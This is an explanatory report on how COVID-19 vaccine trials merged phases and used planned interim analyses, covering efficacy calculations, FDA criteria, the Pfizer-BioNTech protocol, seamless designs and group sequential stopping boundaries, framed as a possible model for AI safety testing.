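# Combined trial phases and planned interim analyses in COVID-19 vaccine trials, and their use for AI safety experiments

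## What do trial phases and interim analyses do?

Vaccine developers normally test a vaccine in people through clinical trials in three numbered phases, each larger than the one before. In 2020 several developers of COVID-19 vaccines merged phases that usually run one after another. They also decided in advance what result would count as success and when they would conduct interim analyses, which examine the results while a trial is still running. AI developers also run experiments under time pressure, to judge whether a system is safe to release, and could in principle commit to similar plans, though how far the comparison holds depends on how a vaccine trial reaches its conclusion.

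### The three phases

Phase 1 is the first use of a vaccine in people. Researchers try several doses, record side effects and measure the immune response. *Past, present, and future of Phase 3 vaccine trial design* (Janani, Phillips and colleagues, 2024) says fewer than 20 people may be enough, while the review *COVID‐19 in early 2023* gives a usual range of 20 to 80. Researchers then use Phase 2, which usually includes 100 to 300 people, to choose the dose and schedule. Neither phase can normally show that a vaccine prevents disease, because too few participants would catch it in the time available.

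Phase 3 measures that protection, which requires thousands or tens of thousands of people. *Marks on COVID-19 vaccine efficacy, EUAs and challenge trials* (Mezher, 2020) reports that Peter Marks, then head of the vaccine centre at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), expected 10,000 to 15,000 people in each group for COVID-19. After a vaccine is licensed, researchers use phase 4 studies to look for side effects too rare to appear in a trial.

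Money is one reason trial phases usually run one after another. Gavi's *How have Covid-19 vaccines been made quickly and safely?* attributes this order to high costs and high failure rates. *From Bench to the Clinic*, a review of mRNA vaccines, cites an analysis of trials from 2000 to 2015 in which 58% of vaccine candidates for infectious diseases advanced from phase 2 to phase 3, and about a third of all candidates reached the public. A company that paid for a phase 3 trial of every candidate at the outset would spend most of the money on failures.

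The other reason is safety, because small early phases limit how many people an unforeseen harm can affect. In the 1960s an experimental vaccine against respiratory syncytial virus made the disease worse in infants who later caught it, and some animal studies of vaccines against earlier coronaviruses showed similar lung damage. The FDA therefore recommended in its guidance to developers, *Development and Licensure of Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2020), that the first trials enrol healthy adults at low risk of severe COVID-19. It wanted safety and immune data from a few hundred people per vaccine, dose and age group before thousands received an injection.

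Between phases, a developer analyses the data, writes the next protocol (the plan for how the trial will run), obtains ethical and regulatory approval, prepares the trial sites and recruits participants. *Vaccine Preparedness for the Next Influenza Pandemic* lists these steps among the reasons routine clinical development takes years. Pfizer normally consults the FDA between phases, according to Pink Sheet's *COVID-19 Vaccines Blaze New Path In the History Of Vaccine Development*.

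### Random assignment, placebo and blinding

In a phase 3 trial, researchers randomly assign participants to receive the vaccine or a placebo, an inactive injection such as saline, and then compare the two groups. This makes the groups alike on average in age, health, occupation and everything else that affects the risk of infection, including things nobody measured. Both groups also go through the epidemic at the same time. COVID-19 rates changed so much from month to month that comparing vaccinated people with an earlier, unvaccinated group would have been close to worthless.

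In a double-blind trial, neither the participants nor the staff who assess them know who received the vaccine. Participants who knew they had the vaccine might take more risks, and a doctor who knew might be slower to order a test. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* describes the individually randomised, double-blind trial as the gold standard for phase 3, and the FDA recommended this design, with a placebo, for COVID-19 efficacy trials.

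The protocol also names a primary endpoint, the one outcome that determines whether the trial succeeds. Otherwise, researchers who recorded a dozen outcomes could pick whichever looked best. The FDA accepted either confirmed infection or confirmed COVID-19, which required symptoms as well as a positive laboratory test. Most developers chose confirmed COVID-19 of any severity. Severe disease matters more to patients, but it is much rarer. *SARS-CoV-2 vaccines* notes that an endpoint of severe disease or death would have required far more participants and might have delayed the results.

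### Vaccine efficacy and the two kinds of error

Vaccine efficacy (VE) is one minus the ratio of the disease rate in the vaccine group to the rate in the placebo group:

VE = 1 − (rate in vaccine group ÷ rate in placebo group)

Suppose 10,000 people receive the vaccine and 10,000 the placebo, and that 40 of the first group and 100 of the second fall ill. The rates are 0.4% and 1%, so their ratio is 0.4 and efficacy is 60%. This means that the vaccine group had 60% fewer cases than it would have had at the placebo group's rate, not that 40% of vaccinated people fell ill. When researchers follow groups of equal size for equal times, they can calculate efficacy from the case counts alone, here 1 − 40/100.

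That 60% is an estimate affected by chance. A statistical test checks whether chance could plausibly explain the result if the vaccine's true efficacy were no higher than a stated low value, the null hypothesis. The type I error rate, or false-positive rate, is the probability of declaring success when the true efficacy is no higher than that value. Power is the probability of declaring success when the true efficacy equals a worthwhile value, which the trial planners must specify. They usually aim for a power of 80% or 90%.

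A confidence interval expresses the same uncertainty as a range. If researchers repeated a trial many times, about 95% of their 95% confidence intervals would contain the true efficacy. In about 2.5% of trials, the whole interval would lie above the true efficacy, so a rule that declares success only when the interval's lower end exceeds the null value has a false-positive rate of about 2.5%. Statisticians call this rate one-sided because it counts only the error of passing a vaccine that should have failed.

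### Why a vaccine trial counts cases

In a trial with equal groups, each new case falls in either the vaccine group or the placebo group, rather like the toss of a biased coin. The bias depends on the efficacy. The chance that a given case comes from the vaccine group is

p = (1 − VE) ÷ (2 − VE)

If a vaccine has no effect, p is 50%. At 30% efficacy it is 41%, at 60% it is 29%, and at 95% it is just under 5%. Estimating efficacy therefore means estimating p, and the precision depends on the number of cases. Participants who stay healthy add almost no information once the sizes of the groups are known.

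A trial of 40,000 people with 20 cases gives less information about a vaccine's efficacy than a trial of 10,000 people with 150 cases. If 30% of the cases in each trial are in the vaccine group, the estimated efficacy is 57% in both. With 20 cases (6 in the vaccine group and 14 in the control group), an exact 95% interval runs from about −19% to about 87%, so the vaccine might work very well or might raise the risk of disease. With 150 cases (45 in the vaccine group and 105 in the control group), the interval runs from about 39% to about 70%.

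The Pfizer-BioNTech trial recorded 170 cases of COVID-19, 8 in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group. Ten of these cases were severe, one in the vaccine group and nine in the placebo group. From these counts, Benkeser, in *At warp speed*, calculated rough intervals for the vaccine's efficacy of 90% to 98% against all COVID-19 and 20% to nearly 100% against severe disease. The second interval is much wider because few cases were severe, even though both intervals come from the same people followed for the same time.

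Planners accordingly work out how many cases they need, and only then how many people. The phase 3 trial reported in *Safety and efficacy of the intranasal spray SARS-CoV-2 vaccine dNS1-RBD* had a null hypothesis of 30% efficacy, an assumed true efficacy of 60%, a one-sided error rate of 2.5% and a power of 90%. A standard approximation for the number of cases is

n = [(1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 1.28 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₀ − p₁)]²

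Here p₀ is the vaccine group's share of cases at 30% efficacy (0.412) and p₁ is its share at 60% (0.286). The 1.96 corresponds to the error rate and the 1.28 to the power. The answer is 150 cases, the same figure the trial's planners reached. They expected 0.85% of the placebo group to fall ill in six months. At that rate, and with 60% efficacy, about 25,000 people would produce 150 cases in that time. The planners also allowed for dropouts and set a target of 32,000 to 40,000 participants.

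A trial of this kind is case-driven, so the analysis happens once a set number of cases has occurred, whatever the date. If the epidemic recedes, the analysis comes later but uses the same amount of information.

### The FDA's criterion of June 2020

In its June 2020 guidance, the FDA recommended that the estimated efficacy for the primary endpoint of a placebo-controlled trial be at least 50%, with the lower bound of the confidence interval above 30%. The interval should be "appropriately alpha-adjusted", meaning widened to allow for repeated analyses, but the guidance doesn't specify an error rate. Benkeser describes the criterion using the conventional one-sided rate of 2.5% for the whole trial. The guidance was not binding on developers or the FDA.

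A trial with 50 cases among the vaccinated and 100 in the placebo group would barely pass, according to Krause, Fleming and colleagues (2020) in *COVID-19 vaccine trials should seek worthwhile efficacy*. The estimate is exactly 50%, and by their calculation the interval just excludes 30%. With an exact binomial interval, the same result would fail, because the lower end is about 29%. *Confidence interval estimation for vaccine efficacy against COVID-19* warns more generally that different methods yield different lower limits, so a developer has good reason to name the method before the data arrive. A vaccine with a true efficacy of exactly 50% would fail the 50% condition about half the time, because its estimate is about as likely to fall below 50% as above.

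With a null hypothesis of zero efficacy, the trial would have required only 53 cases instead of 150, according to the formula above with p₀ set to 50%. But rejecting that hypothesis would show only that a vaccine has some efficacy. With about 600 cases, an observed efficacy of 15% would be enough to exclude zero.

Krause and colleagues argued that a weakly effective vaccine could make the pandemic worse. People might drop other precautions, and governments might relax controls, in the mistaken belief that vaccinated people were immune. Such a vaccine would also hinder the development of better ones, because developers might have to test them against it instead of a placebo, in larger and slower trials. A later vaccine tested against an existing one only has to be shown to be not much worse. Under the FDA's guidance, it could pass if the data ruled out a relative efficacy below −10%, which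 means a disease rate roughly 10% higher than with the existing vaccine. A weak vaccine could therefore allow an even weaker one to pass, a decline that statisticians call biocreep.

Testing many candidates raised the chance that a weak vaccine would pass by luck, as Fink (2020) told the FDA's outside advisers in October 2020 in *Licensure and Emergency Use Authorization of Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19*. If ten vaccines each had a true efficacy equal to the null value, and each were tested separately at the 2.5% level, the chance that at least one would pass would be about 22%. With the null at 30%, a vaccine that passed this way would still prevent about 30% of cases.

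Marks said in July 2020 that the FDA had no calculation to show for the 50%, according to Mezher's report. He described it as the level the agency could tolerate. A much lower threshold would have let through vaccines with very little effect, and a threshold of 70% or 80% might have meant no vaccine until the population had acquired immunity through infection. *US FDA Removes Minimum Efficacy Bar For COVID-19 Vaccines* (Gingery, 2023) reported in October 2023 that the FDA had dropped both the 50% threshold and the 30% lower bound. The revised guidance asks only that developers justify their thresholds. In May 2025 the agency's leaders again asked for a lower bound "ideally above 30%" in new trials of booster doses for healthier people, according to CIDRAP's *FDA significantly limits COVID-19 vaccine recommendations*.

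### Interim analyses and the changes of 2020

Traditional phase 3 trials had a fixed design, with one analysis at the end. A trial with interim analyses may stop sooner. Its protocol sets a success boundary for each analysis, which is the result needed to declare success at that point. It often also sets a futility boundary, at which the trial may stop because success has become unlikely. Each extra analysis adds a chance of declaring success by luck, so the boundaries have to be stricter than they would be for a single analysis. The World Health Organization's planned Solidarity Vaccines Trial would report success if there were at most 10 cases among the vaccinated against 40 in the placebo group at the first analysis, 30 against 70 at the second, or 50 against 100 at the third.

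The FDA wanted the same 50% and 30% criterion met at any interim analysis for efficacy, and Fink confirmed that a developer could request emergency authorisation after one. According to Janani and colleagues, five large phase 3 COVID-19 vaccine trials used designs with interim analyses and stopped early for efficacy. A planned interim analysis does not always happen. The intranasal vaccine trial had scheduled one at 75 cases, but infections rose so fast that the count passed 150 before the researchers could carry it out, so they went straight to the final analysis.

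Interim analyses were one of many measures that shortened development. CEPI (2022), an international coalition that funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, catalogued 37 innovations that accelerated the development, early manufacture and authorisation of COVID-19 vaccines, and named parallel work as one of the principles behind them. Four changes matter most here:

- Developers merged phases. Pfizer put its COVID-19 programme into one all-in-one protocol.
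- They planned analyses early in the life of the trial, at set numbers of cases.
- Regulators reviewed data as they arrived, before an application was complete.
- Manufacturers made doses before they had results. One developer told Pink Sheet that it aimed to have about 100 million ready around the start of phase 3.

The rest of this report covers merged phases and early analyses in the most detail because they affect what a trial can prove. Early review and early manufacture did not affect the trials' statistics, so it covers them mainly for the time they saved.

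## How were trial phases combined, and what could go wrong?

COVID-19 vaccine developers combined trial phases in three ways. Moderna ran separate trials that overlapped in time. Oxford-AstraZeneca and Janssen merged phases 1 and 2 into one trial and relied mainly on later trials to measure efficacy. Pfizer and BioNTech covered all three phases in one protocol. Each approach shortened the wait between phases, but they differed in whose data counted towards the final result. Reusing early data in that result creates the statistical risk.

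### Overlapping trials, merged trials and a single protocol

Moderna's vaccine went through separate phase 1, 2 and 3 trials in the usual order, but phase 3 began while researchers were still following the phase 2 participants. The US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases began phase 1 in March 2020, Moderna started a phase 2 trial of 600 adults at the end of May, and phase 3 began on 27 July. This overlap raises no new statistical question, because each trial has its own participants and analysis, and the efficacy result depends on phase 3 alone. But it means that thousands of people receive a vaccine before phase 2 has had time to reveal a problem.

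The University of Oxford, AstraZeneca's partner, began a phase 1/2 trial in the UK in April 2020. A phase 1/2 trial combines two stages that measure much the same things, side effects and immune responses, in growing numbers of people. Oxford followed it with a phase 2/3 trial in the UK in late May and a phase 3 trial in Brazil in June. Some volunteers in the phase 2/3 trial received half the intended first dose. Janssen started its phase 1/2 trial in July and a separate phase 3 trial in September.

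Pfizer and BioNTech vaccinated their first US participants in early May and began the phase 2/3 part of the same trial on 27 July. Moderna, which used separate protocols, began its phase 3 the same day, so a single protocol was not necessary to reach large-scale testing that month.

### The Pfizer-BioNTech trial step by step

BioNTech, which had developed the vaccine candidates, sponsored the trial, and Pfizer ran it. Their protocol, *A Phase 1/2/3, Placebo-Controlled, Randomized, Observer-Blind, Dose-Finding Study*, changed several times during phase 1. The companies dropped some candidates before testing them in this trial. They also added a 50-microgram dose in one amendment and removed it two amendments later, as data arrived from this trial and from a parallel BioNTech trial in Germany.

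The two remaining candidates were BNT162b1, which carries instructions for the receptor-binding domain (the part of the virus's spike protein that attaches to human cells), and BNT162b2, which carries instructions for the whole spike. Phase 1 compared four doses of BNT162b1 (10, 20, 30 and 100 micrograms) and three of BNT162b2 (10, 20 and 30), each given as two injections 21 days apart. The 195 participants were divided into 13 groups by candidate, dose and age (18 to 55 or 65 to 85). In each group, 12 people received the vaccine and 3 the placebo.

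For the first candidate or dose, staff could vaccinate no more than five people on the first day. They watched them for at least four hours and waited at least 24 hours before vaccinating the rest of the group. An internal review committee of Pfizer staff examined at least seven days of safety data before allowing the next higher dose in younger adults. Older adults could start only after the committee had accepted the safety data from younger adults at the same or a higher dose.

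These precautions protected participants from common, fast-acting harms. In a group of 12 vaccinated people, a side effect that affects one person in ten has about a 72% chance of appearing at least once, while one that affects one in a hundred has about an 11% chance.

The same committee chose which candidate would go forward. It considered safety and the immune response after the second dose, including neutralising antibodies, which stop the virus from infecting cells. At comparable doses the two candidates produced similar levels of these antibodies, but BNT162b2 caused fewer and milder reactions such as fever and chills, especially in older adults. The developers selected BNT162b2 at 30 micrograms. Nobody yet knew what antibody level would protect a person, and the protocol required only a response "expected to be associated with protection".

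Phase 2/3 then compared this vaccine and dose with a placebo. The first 360 participants, 180 in each group, were the "phase 2" portion. A statistical team that knew each participant's group analysed side effects up to seven days after the second injection and antibodies up to one month after it. The data monitoring committee reviewed the analysis, and the developers submitted it to regulators. The last of the 360 would take about seven weeks to provide these data, and enrolment could continue in the meantime.

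This check was more sensitive than phase 1 but could still miss uncommon side effects. Among 180 vaccinated people, a side effect with a true rate of 1% has about an 84% chance of appearing at least once, but one with a rate of 0.1% has only about a 16% chance. Myocarditis, which regulators later linked to mRNA vaccines, is rarer than 0.1% even in young men, so a check on 360 people was unlikely to find it.

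The developers planned to enrol 43,998 people in phase 2/3, half of them in each group and at least 40% of them over 55. They wanted 164 cases of COVID-19, enough for 90% power to show that efficacy exceeded 30% if its true value was 60%. They assumed that 1.3% of the placebo group would fall ill in a year, that the cases would accumulate within six months and that 20% of participants would have to be excluded from the analysis. That leaves about 17,600 people per group. At 60% efficacy, there would be roughly 114 cases in the placebo group and 46 in the vaccine group after six months, close to the target.

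The vaccine and the saline placebo look different, so the staff who prepared and gave the injections had to know which was which. Pfizer and BioNTech therefore called the trial "observer-blind", meaning that participants, investigators and the staff who assessed participants' health did not know who was in which group. How much the companies' own staff knew about the group assignments changed between phases.

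| Step | Participants | Who knew the assignments, besides staff handling injections | Part of the efficacy analysis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 195 planned, in 13 groups | Company staff | No |
| First 360 in phase 2/3 | 180 vaccine, 180 placebo | A separate statistical team and the data monitoring committee | Yes |
| Rest of phase 2/3 | About 43,600 | Separate company teams with limited roles, and the data monitoring committee | Yes |

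Throughout phase 2/3, most company staff did not know which participants were in which group. One team that knew the assignments prepared documents for regulators, but it could not see how the COVID-19 cases divided between the groups unless the data monitoring committee found that the vaccine had met the success rule. Laboratory staff who measured antibodies did not know the assignments in any phase. The main efficacy analysis counted cases that began at least seven days after the second injection. It excluded participants with HIV, whom the developers planned to analyse separately.

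### When early data count towards the final result

*Modern Clinical Trials* (Burdon, Jaki and colleagues, 2026), a review of trial designs for cancer drugs, classifies seamless designs by how they use the early data. An operationally seamless trial runs both phases under one protocol with no gap between them, but analyses their data separately. An inferentially seamless trial also has no gap, but it includes the early participants in the final analysis, so it needs fewer new ones.

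Pooling early and later data is risky when the trial used the early data to choose what to test. Suppose a trial compares three doses of a vaccine with a placebo, and none of the doses works. The planners expect 10 cases in each of the four groups by the end of the first stage. The counts vary around 10 by chance, and the developer keeps the dose with the fewest cases. The lowest of the three counts averages about 7.4, so the chosen dose will typically seem to prevent about 26% of cases.

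The trial then continues with the chosen dose and the placebo until each group has produced, on average, another 10 cases. The selection does not affect these new cases, which on average show no difference between the groups. But the pooled totals average about 17.4 cases for the chosen dose and 20 for the placebo, an apparent efficacy of 13%, so the new data reduce the exaggeration but do not remove it.

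The false-positive rate rises for the same reason. With enough cases for the usual approximations to hold, the useless dose would pass an ordinary test at the 2.5% level on the pooled data about 5.2% of the time. If the developer tested the winner on the first-stage data alone, the rate would be about 6.3%, or 7.3% (1 − 0.975³) if each dose had its own placebo group. The false-positive rate increases with the number of arms and with the share of the final data that comes from the selection stage.

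### Remedies for selection

The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of arms, so each of the three doses would have to pass at about 0.83% instead of 2.5%. Dunnett's method allows slightly more, about 0.9%, because doses compared with the same placebo group tend to look good or bad together. Both corrections protect against false positives but somewhat reduce the trial's power.

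A combination test applies the correction only to the stage where the selection happened. It starts from a p-value for each stage, the probability of a result at least as favourable as the one observed if the dose had no effect. Suppose dose A looks best in the first stage, with a p-value of 1%. Multiplying by three, for the three chances the trial had to find a lucky dose, gives 3%. In the second stage, dose A has a p-value of 10%. The statistician converts each p-value to a z-score, the matching point on the standard normal curve (1.88 and 1.28 here), and adds the two with weights that the planners fixed in advance. With equal weights the calculation is

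z = (1.88 + 1.28) ÷ √2 = 2.24

This gives a combined p-value of about 1.3%, so the dose passes at the 2.5% level. Without the correction, the p-value would have been about 0.5%. The method works because the second-stage participants are new. Their results can favour a useless dose only by chance, no matter how the developer chose dose A.

Closed testing extends this protection to claims about individual doses. To claim that dose A works, investigators must reject four hypotheses: that A has no effect, that neither A nor B has an effect, that neither A nor C has an effect, and that none of the three has an effect. Suppose A and B have no effect and C works. To make a false claim for A or B, investigators would have to reject the hypothesis that neither has an effect. Because that hypothesis is true, they would reject it at most 2.5% of the time. The same reasoning covers every other mixture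 of effective and ineffective doses. In the example above, the corrected first-stage p-values for the four hypotheses are 1%, 2%, 2% and 3%. Once these are combined with the second-stage results, even the hypothesis with the 3% p-value can be rejected, so investigators can claim that dose A works.

According to *Adaptive two-stage seamless sequential design for clinical trials* (2024), converting corrected p-values to z-scores makes the test stricter than necessary and discards the information needed to estimate the size of the effect. Its proposed method adds the raw statistics from the two stages and sets the success boundary on the assumption that the developer always picks the best-looking arm. Picking any other arm, such as a lower dose with fewer side effects, can only reduce the false-positive rate, so the developer does not have to write down the selection rule beforehand. The method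 assumes that the arms' results do not tend to move in opposite directions, which is reasonable for several doses of one drug but less so for very different treatments or outcomes.

### Why the Pfizer-BioNTech choice did little harm to the error rate

Pfizer and BioNTech needed none of these corrections for their choice of vaccine, because the people whose data guided that choice were not in the efficacy analysis. Luck may well have favoured BNT162b2 at 30 micrograms in phase 1, for example if its volunteers happened to be strong responders or less prone to fever. But that luck could not affect the efficacy result, which depended on COVID-19 cases in different people. The large comparison began with one vaccine and no cases, as in a conventional phase 3 trial.

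Choosing a dose by antibodies rather than cases would not by itself have prevented bias. Suppose a trial picks the dose with the highest antibody levels and then counts COVID-19 cases among the same people. If people with strong immune responses are also less likely to fall ill for other reasons, such as better general health, the chosen group will tend to contain more of them by chance and have fewer cases even if the vaccine does nothing. Burdon and colleagues warn of this bias when the early and late outcomes are correlated. One solution they describe is to use data from separate time periods for the two outcomes.

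The first 360 participants in phase 2/3 did count towards efficacy, so that part of the trial pooled early and later data. But the developers had already chosen a vaccine and a dose, so they used the review to decide whether to continue or stop, not to choose between arms. An extra opportunity to stop makes a useless vaccine less likely to pass the trial.

The developers risked choosing the wrong vaccine. If antibodies had been a poor predictor of protection, or if results from groups of 12 had been wrong about which candidate was better tolerated, they would have tested the wrong one in 44,000 people. That would have reduced the chance of success without changing the false-positive rate. The separation also explains why company staff could see phase 1 assignments. Burdon and colleagues note that unblinding people at the end of phase 2 does no damage in a conventional programme, because phase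 3 starts afresh. In a trial that reuses phase 2 data, knowing the assignments can bias the rest of the trial.

Horizon III, a trial in advanced colorectal cancer, went further than the Pfizer-BioNTech trial by choosing a dose and keeping the early patients. In phase 2 it compared two doses of the drug cediranib with the standard drug, bevacizumab, each added to chemotherapy. The data monitoring committee judged that the 20-milligram dose had met the criteria for safety and tumour response, and the trial continued with that dose and the standard treatment. The two phases shared 225 patients, and Burdon and colleagues cite an estimate that the design saved one to two years. The dose selection used tumour response, while the final analysis used the time until the cancer progressed or the patient died. On that measure, the trial could not rule out that cediranib was meaningfully worse than bevacizumab.

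Burdon and colleagues say that merging phases would have been a mistake in CheckMate 143, a trial in the brain cancer glioblastoma, because too much was uncertain about the dose and how the drug worked. A merged design requires developers to plan recruitment, decision rules and the final analysis before they have seen any phase 2 results. In early 2020, there was almost too much uncertainty to merge phases for COVID-19 vaccines too. Pfizer and BioNTech acknowledged that they lacked the experimental data to validate their starting dose and had chosen it from experience with similar RNA carrying instructions for proteins from other viruses.

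### What a simulated vaccine trial gained

In 2024 researchers used simulations to estimate how a seamless phase 2/3 design would have changed a trial of a vaccine against nine types of human papillomavirus (HPV), the cause of most cervical cancers. The original trial compared antibody levels after vaccination in young men and young women. It would fail if the response to any of the nine types was inadequate.

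The simulated seamless trial tested three doses against a control vaccine. It stopped at the end of phase 2 if the chance of eventual success looked too low. Otherwise it continued with the best dose and a recalculated number of phase 3 participants, and it could succeed early at an analysis during phase 3. A combination test kept the recalculation from raising the error rate, and a strict success boundary at the early analysis guarded against the extra chance of a lucky result. The researchers compared this design with a conventional programme of 10 months of phase 2, a 6-month gap and 12 months of phase 3, and ran 10,000 simulated trials for each set of assumptions.

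Averaged over the scenarios in which the vaccine worked, the seamless design used about 556 fewer participants, finished about 10 months sooner and had 3.7% more power. When the vaccine was worse than the control, the seamless design used about 888 fewer participants, and the false-positive rate stayed below 2.5%. If the new vaccine performed as well as the real one had, the nine-type trial finished about 12 months sooner than the conventional trial, which took 28 months. Six of the months saved are the assumed gap between phases, and the other six must come from stopping phase 3 early, which a conventional phase 3 trial with interim analyses could also do.

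The savings for an ineffective vaccine need more cautious interpretation. With nine independent responses to satisfy, the seamless design stopped 95% of ineffective trials early and saved about 17 months and 1,230 participants on average. But the simulated conventional programme always ran to the end with 1,920 people, even when its phase 2 results were poor, whereas a real developer could cancel phase 3. Much of the benefit therefore comes from having a stopping rule, which a programme with separate phases can also have.

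The researchers also simulated a version of the seamless design that dropped any dose whose rate of severe side effects exceeded the control's. Because of chance variation, this rule eliminated the highest dose, which was also the most effective, in at least 19% of simulated trials. With the rule, the seamless design had up to 24 percentage points less power than the conventional one for effective vaccines. The researchers argued that this comparison was unfair because the conventional programme ignored safety when it chose a dose. That is a reasonable defence, but it also means we can't tell from the simulation how much power would be lost by merging the phases if both designs applied the same safety rule.

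The results apply only partly to COVID-19, because antibodies can be measured in everyone within months, while the number of disease cases depends on the epidemic. Regulators also tend to want at least 3,000 people to receive a new kind of vaccine, which would cancel most of the reduction in participants when the vaccine works.

### ACTIV-2 and the problem of a changing pandemic

ACTIV-2, sponsored by the US National Institutes of Health, used a phase 2/3 design to test COVID-19 treatments in people who were not in hospital. It was a platform trial, so new drugs could be added while it ran and share a placebo group. The trial went from a submitted concept to its first participant in two and a half months, and it enrolled 4,043 people in seven countries between August 2020 and January 2022 (Currier, Moser and colleagues, 2023, *ACTIV-2*).

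Phase 2 measured how long symptoms lasted and how quickly the virus disappeared from the nose and throat, while phase 3 measured hospitalisations and deaths within 28 days. A drug could therefore advance to phase 3 because of its effect on the virus, without evidence that it prevented hospitalisation. Seven treatments entered phase 2 and three advanced to phase 3.

Few drugs passed as planned through the phase 2/3 design that Giganti, Chew and colleagues (2025) call seamless in *Implementation of a seamless phase 2/3 study design*. Only the antibody pair amubarvimab and romlusevimab had a placebo comparison in both phases (Moser, Chew and colleagues, 2023, *Pooling Different Placebos as a Control Group in a Randomized Platform Trial*). Another antibody, bamlanivimab, had no control group in phase 3. Giving high-risk patients a placebo became hard to justify once other treatments had emergency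 authorisation, and according to *The statistical design and analysis of pandemic platform trials*, the trial moved away from placebo comparisons.

The third treatment, SAB-185, was therefore compared with an authorised antibody combination in phase 3. The Omicron variant arrived during enrolment. The comparison drug worked poorly against it, and few participants were being hospitalised or dying, so the investigators stopped the comparison early, after enrolling 733 people. Investigators running a merged trial choose the phase 3 comparison before they know how the disease or the standard treatment will change. Starting phase 3 sooner leaves less time for such changes, but they still happened during ACTIV-2.

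Sharing placebo groups in ACTIV-2 reduced the number of participants needed by less than expected. Moser and colleagues estimate a 26% reduction during the months when several drugs were in phase 2 together, from 1,320 participants to 972, but only 6% across all placebo-controlled comparisons. More than half of the participants were eligible for just one drug when they joined. Placebo recipients in phase 3 also could not serve as controls for drugs in phase 2, because they had fewer visits and tests. ACTIV-2 controlled the false-positive rate separately for each drug, an approach the FDA accepts, so the chance of at least one false positive across the platform was higher than for any single drug.

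The single protocol also created extra work. Each new drug required a new protocol version, which caused regulatory delays at many sites, especially outside the United States. Clinics offering several drugs had to check every volunteer against each drug's eligibility rules, keep all the products in stock and find space for infusions. Consent forms grew longer with every drug added, and Currier and colleagues suspect that the longer visits discouraged some volunteers.

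## Why do early looks raise the false-positive rate, and how is it controlled?

Each early look at a trial's data raises the chance of a false success. Statisticians worked out several ways to correct for this decades before COVID-19, but they still disagree about whether Bayesian trials need such a correction.

### How repeated testing adds false positives

At each look the statistician calculates a z-statistic, which is the distance between the result and the null hypothesis in units of the standard error (the typical size of chance variation). A trial with K looks declares success if the statistic exceeds its threshold c at any of them, so the overall type I error rate is

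α = P(z₁ > c₁ or z₂ > c₂ or … or z_K > c_K, given that the null hypothesis is true)

Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, simulated a trial of a treatment that did nothing, so patients in both groups had a 30% chance of success. When the trial was 40% complete, each group had 143 people, with 45 successes in one group and 29 in the other. The two-sided p-value was 0.042, below the usual threshold of 0.05, and investigators who stopped the trial there would have reported a benefit. At the end, the gap was still 16 people, but each group was about two and a half times as large and the p-value was 0.21.

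Zhou and Ji (2021), in *On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs*, calculated how repeated looks raise the false-positive rate in a trial of up to 1,000 patients. The trial declares success if the posterior probability of a benefit exceeds 0.95 at any look. Before any data, the analysis treats benefit and harm as equally likely. If the drug does nothing, the overall false-positive rate is 5% with one look, 8% with two, 13% with five, 17% with ten, 30% with 100 and 39% with 1,000.

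The false-positive rate rises more slowly than it would if each look used new patients. Five separate trials at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵). Looks within one trial share data, so a useless drug that fails at 800 patients will probably fail at 1,000. But if the looks continue indefinitely with a fixed threshold, the rate approaches 100%. The z-statistic of a useless drug will eventually cross the threshold, because it typically changes about as much between 100 and 1,000 patients as between 10 and 100.

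### Pocock and O'Brien-Fleming boundaries

In the 1970s statisticians devised group sequential designs, in which the trial has a fixed number of looks and a threshold for each. Stuart Pocock used the same threshold at every look:

c_j = C_P

Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming made the threshold high at first and lower later:

c_j = C_OF × √(K ÷ j)

Here j is the number of the look. Planners calculate the constants C_P and C_OF numerically so that the overall error rate equals the permitted one. For five equally spaced looks and a one-sided rate of 2.5%, C_P is 2.41 and C_OF is 2.04, compared with 1.96 for a single analysis.

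The table applies these boundaries to the 150-case trial described earlier, which had a null hypothesis of 30% efficacy, with a look after every 30 cases. The figures in brackets are the largest number of cases the vaccine group could have and still cross the boundary, by the normal approximation. The last two columns are for a spending function, explained below.

| Cases so far | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming | Lan-DeMets version of O'Brien-Fleming | Error spent so far |
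|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.41 (5) | 4.56 (0) | 4.88 | 0.00005% |
| 60 | 2.41 (15) | 3.23 (12) | 3.36 | 0.04% |
| 90 | 2.41 (25) | 2.63 (24) | 2.68 | 0.38% |
| 120 | 2.41 (36) | 2.28 (37) | 2.29 | 1.22% |
| 150 | 2.41 (47) | 2.04 (49) | 2.03 | 2.5% |

Measured in cases, the O'Brien-Fleming rule requires the same shortfall at every look, about 12.3 fewer vaccine-group cases than expected if the vaccine were 30% effective. After 30 total cases, about 12.4 would be expected in the vaccine group, so the trial can stop only if there are none. After 150 total cases, about 62 would be expected, and the trial can stop if there are 49 or fewer.

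The choice of boundary matters most for a highly effective vaccine. At 95% efficacy, a trial with Pocock's boundary would stop at the first look more than 99% of the time. With the O'Brien-Fleming boundary, it would stop there only 23% of the time, though it would almost certainly stop by 60 cases.

Pocock's boundary makes it harder to succeed at the final analysis than O'Brien and Fleming's does. A trial with 48 or 49 of its 150 cases in the vaccine group would pass a single analysis but fail Pocock's final look. To keep 90% power, planners have to raise the maximum from 150 cases to about 181 with Pocock's boundary, but only to about 154 with O'Brien and Fleming's.

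A third common rule, named after Richard Peto, sets a very strict threshold for every interim look and keeps the usual threshold for the final one. In the version Ciolino and colleagues describe, the two-sided p-value must be below 0.001 at the first four looks and below 0.05 at the last. The one-sided false-positive rate can go slightly above the permitted 2.5%, but it can't exceed 2.7% (four times 0.05%, plus 2.5%).

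### Spending functions and looks at unplanned times

The original methods of Pocock and of O'Brien and Fleming require a fixed number of looks at known points. Real trials seldom keep to this schedule, because the data monitoring committee meets on a particular day and cases keep arriving until then. In 1983 Gordon Lan and David DeMets proposed that planners fix in advance the rate at which the trial uses up its permitted error, then calculate each threshold at the time of the look.

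Their spending function α(t) gives the error the trial may have used by the time it has a fraction t of its planned information, which in a case-driven trial is the number of cases so far divided by the number planned. It rises from 0 at the start to the full permitted rate at the end. A function that behaves like the O'Brien-Fleming boundary is

α(t) = 2 × [1 − Φ(2.24 ÷ √t)]

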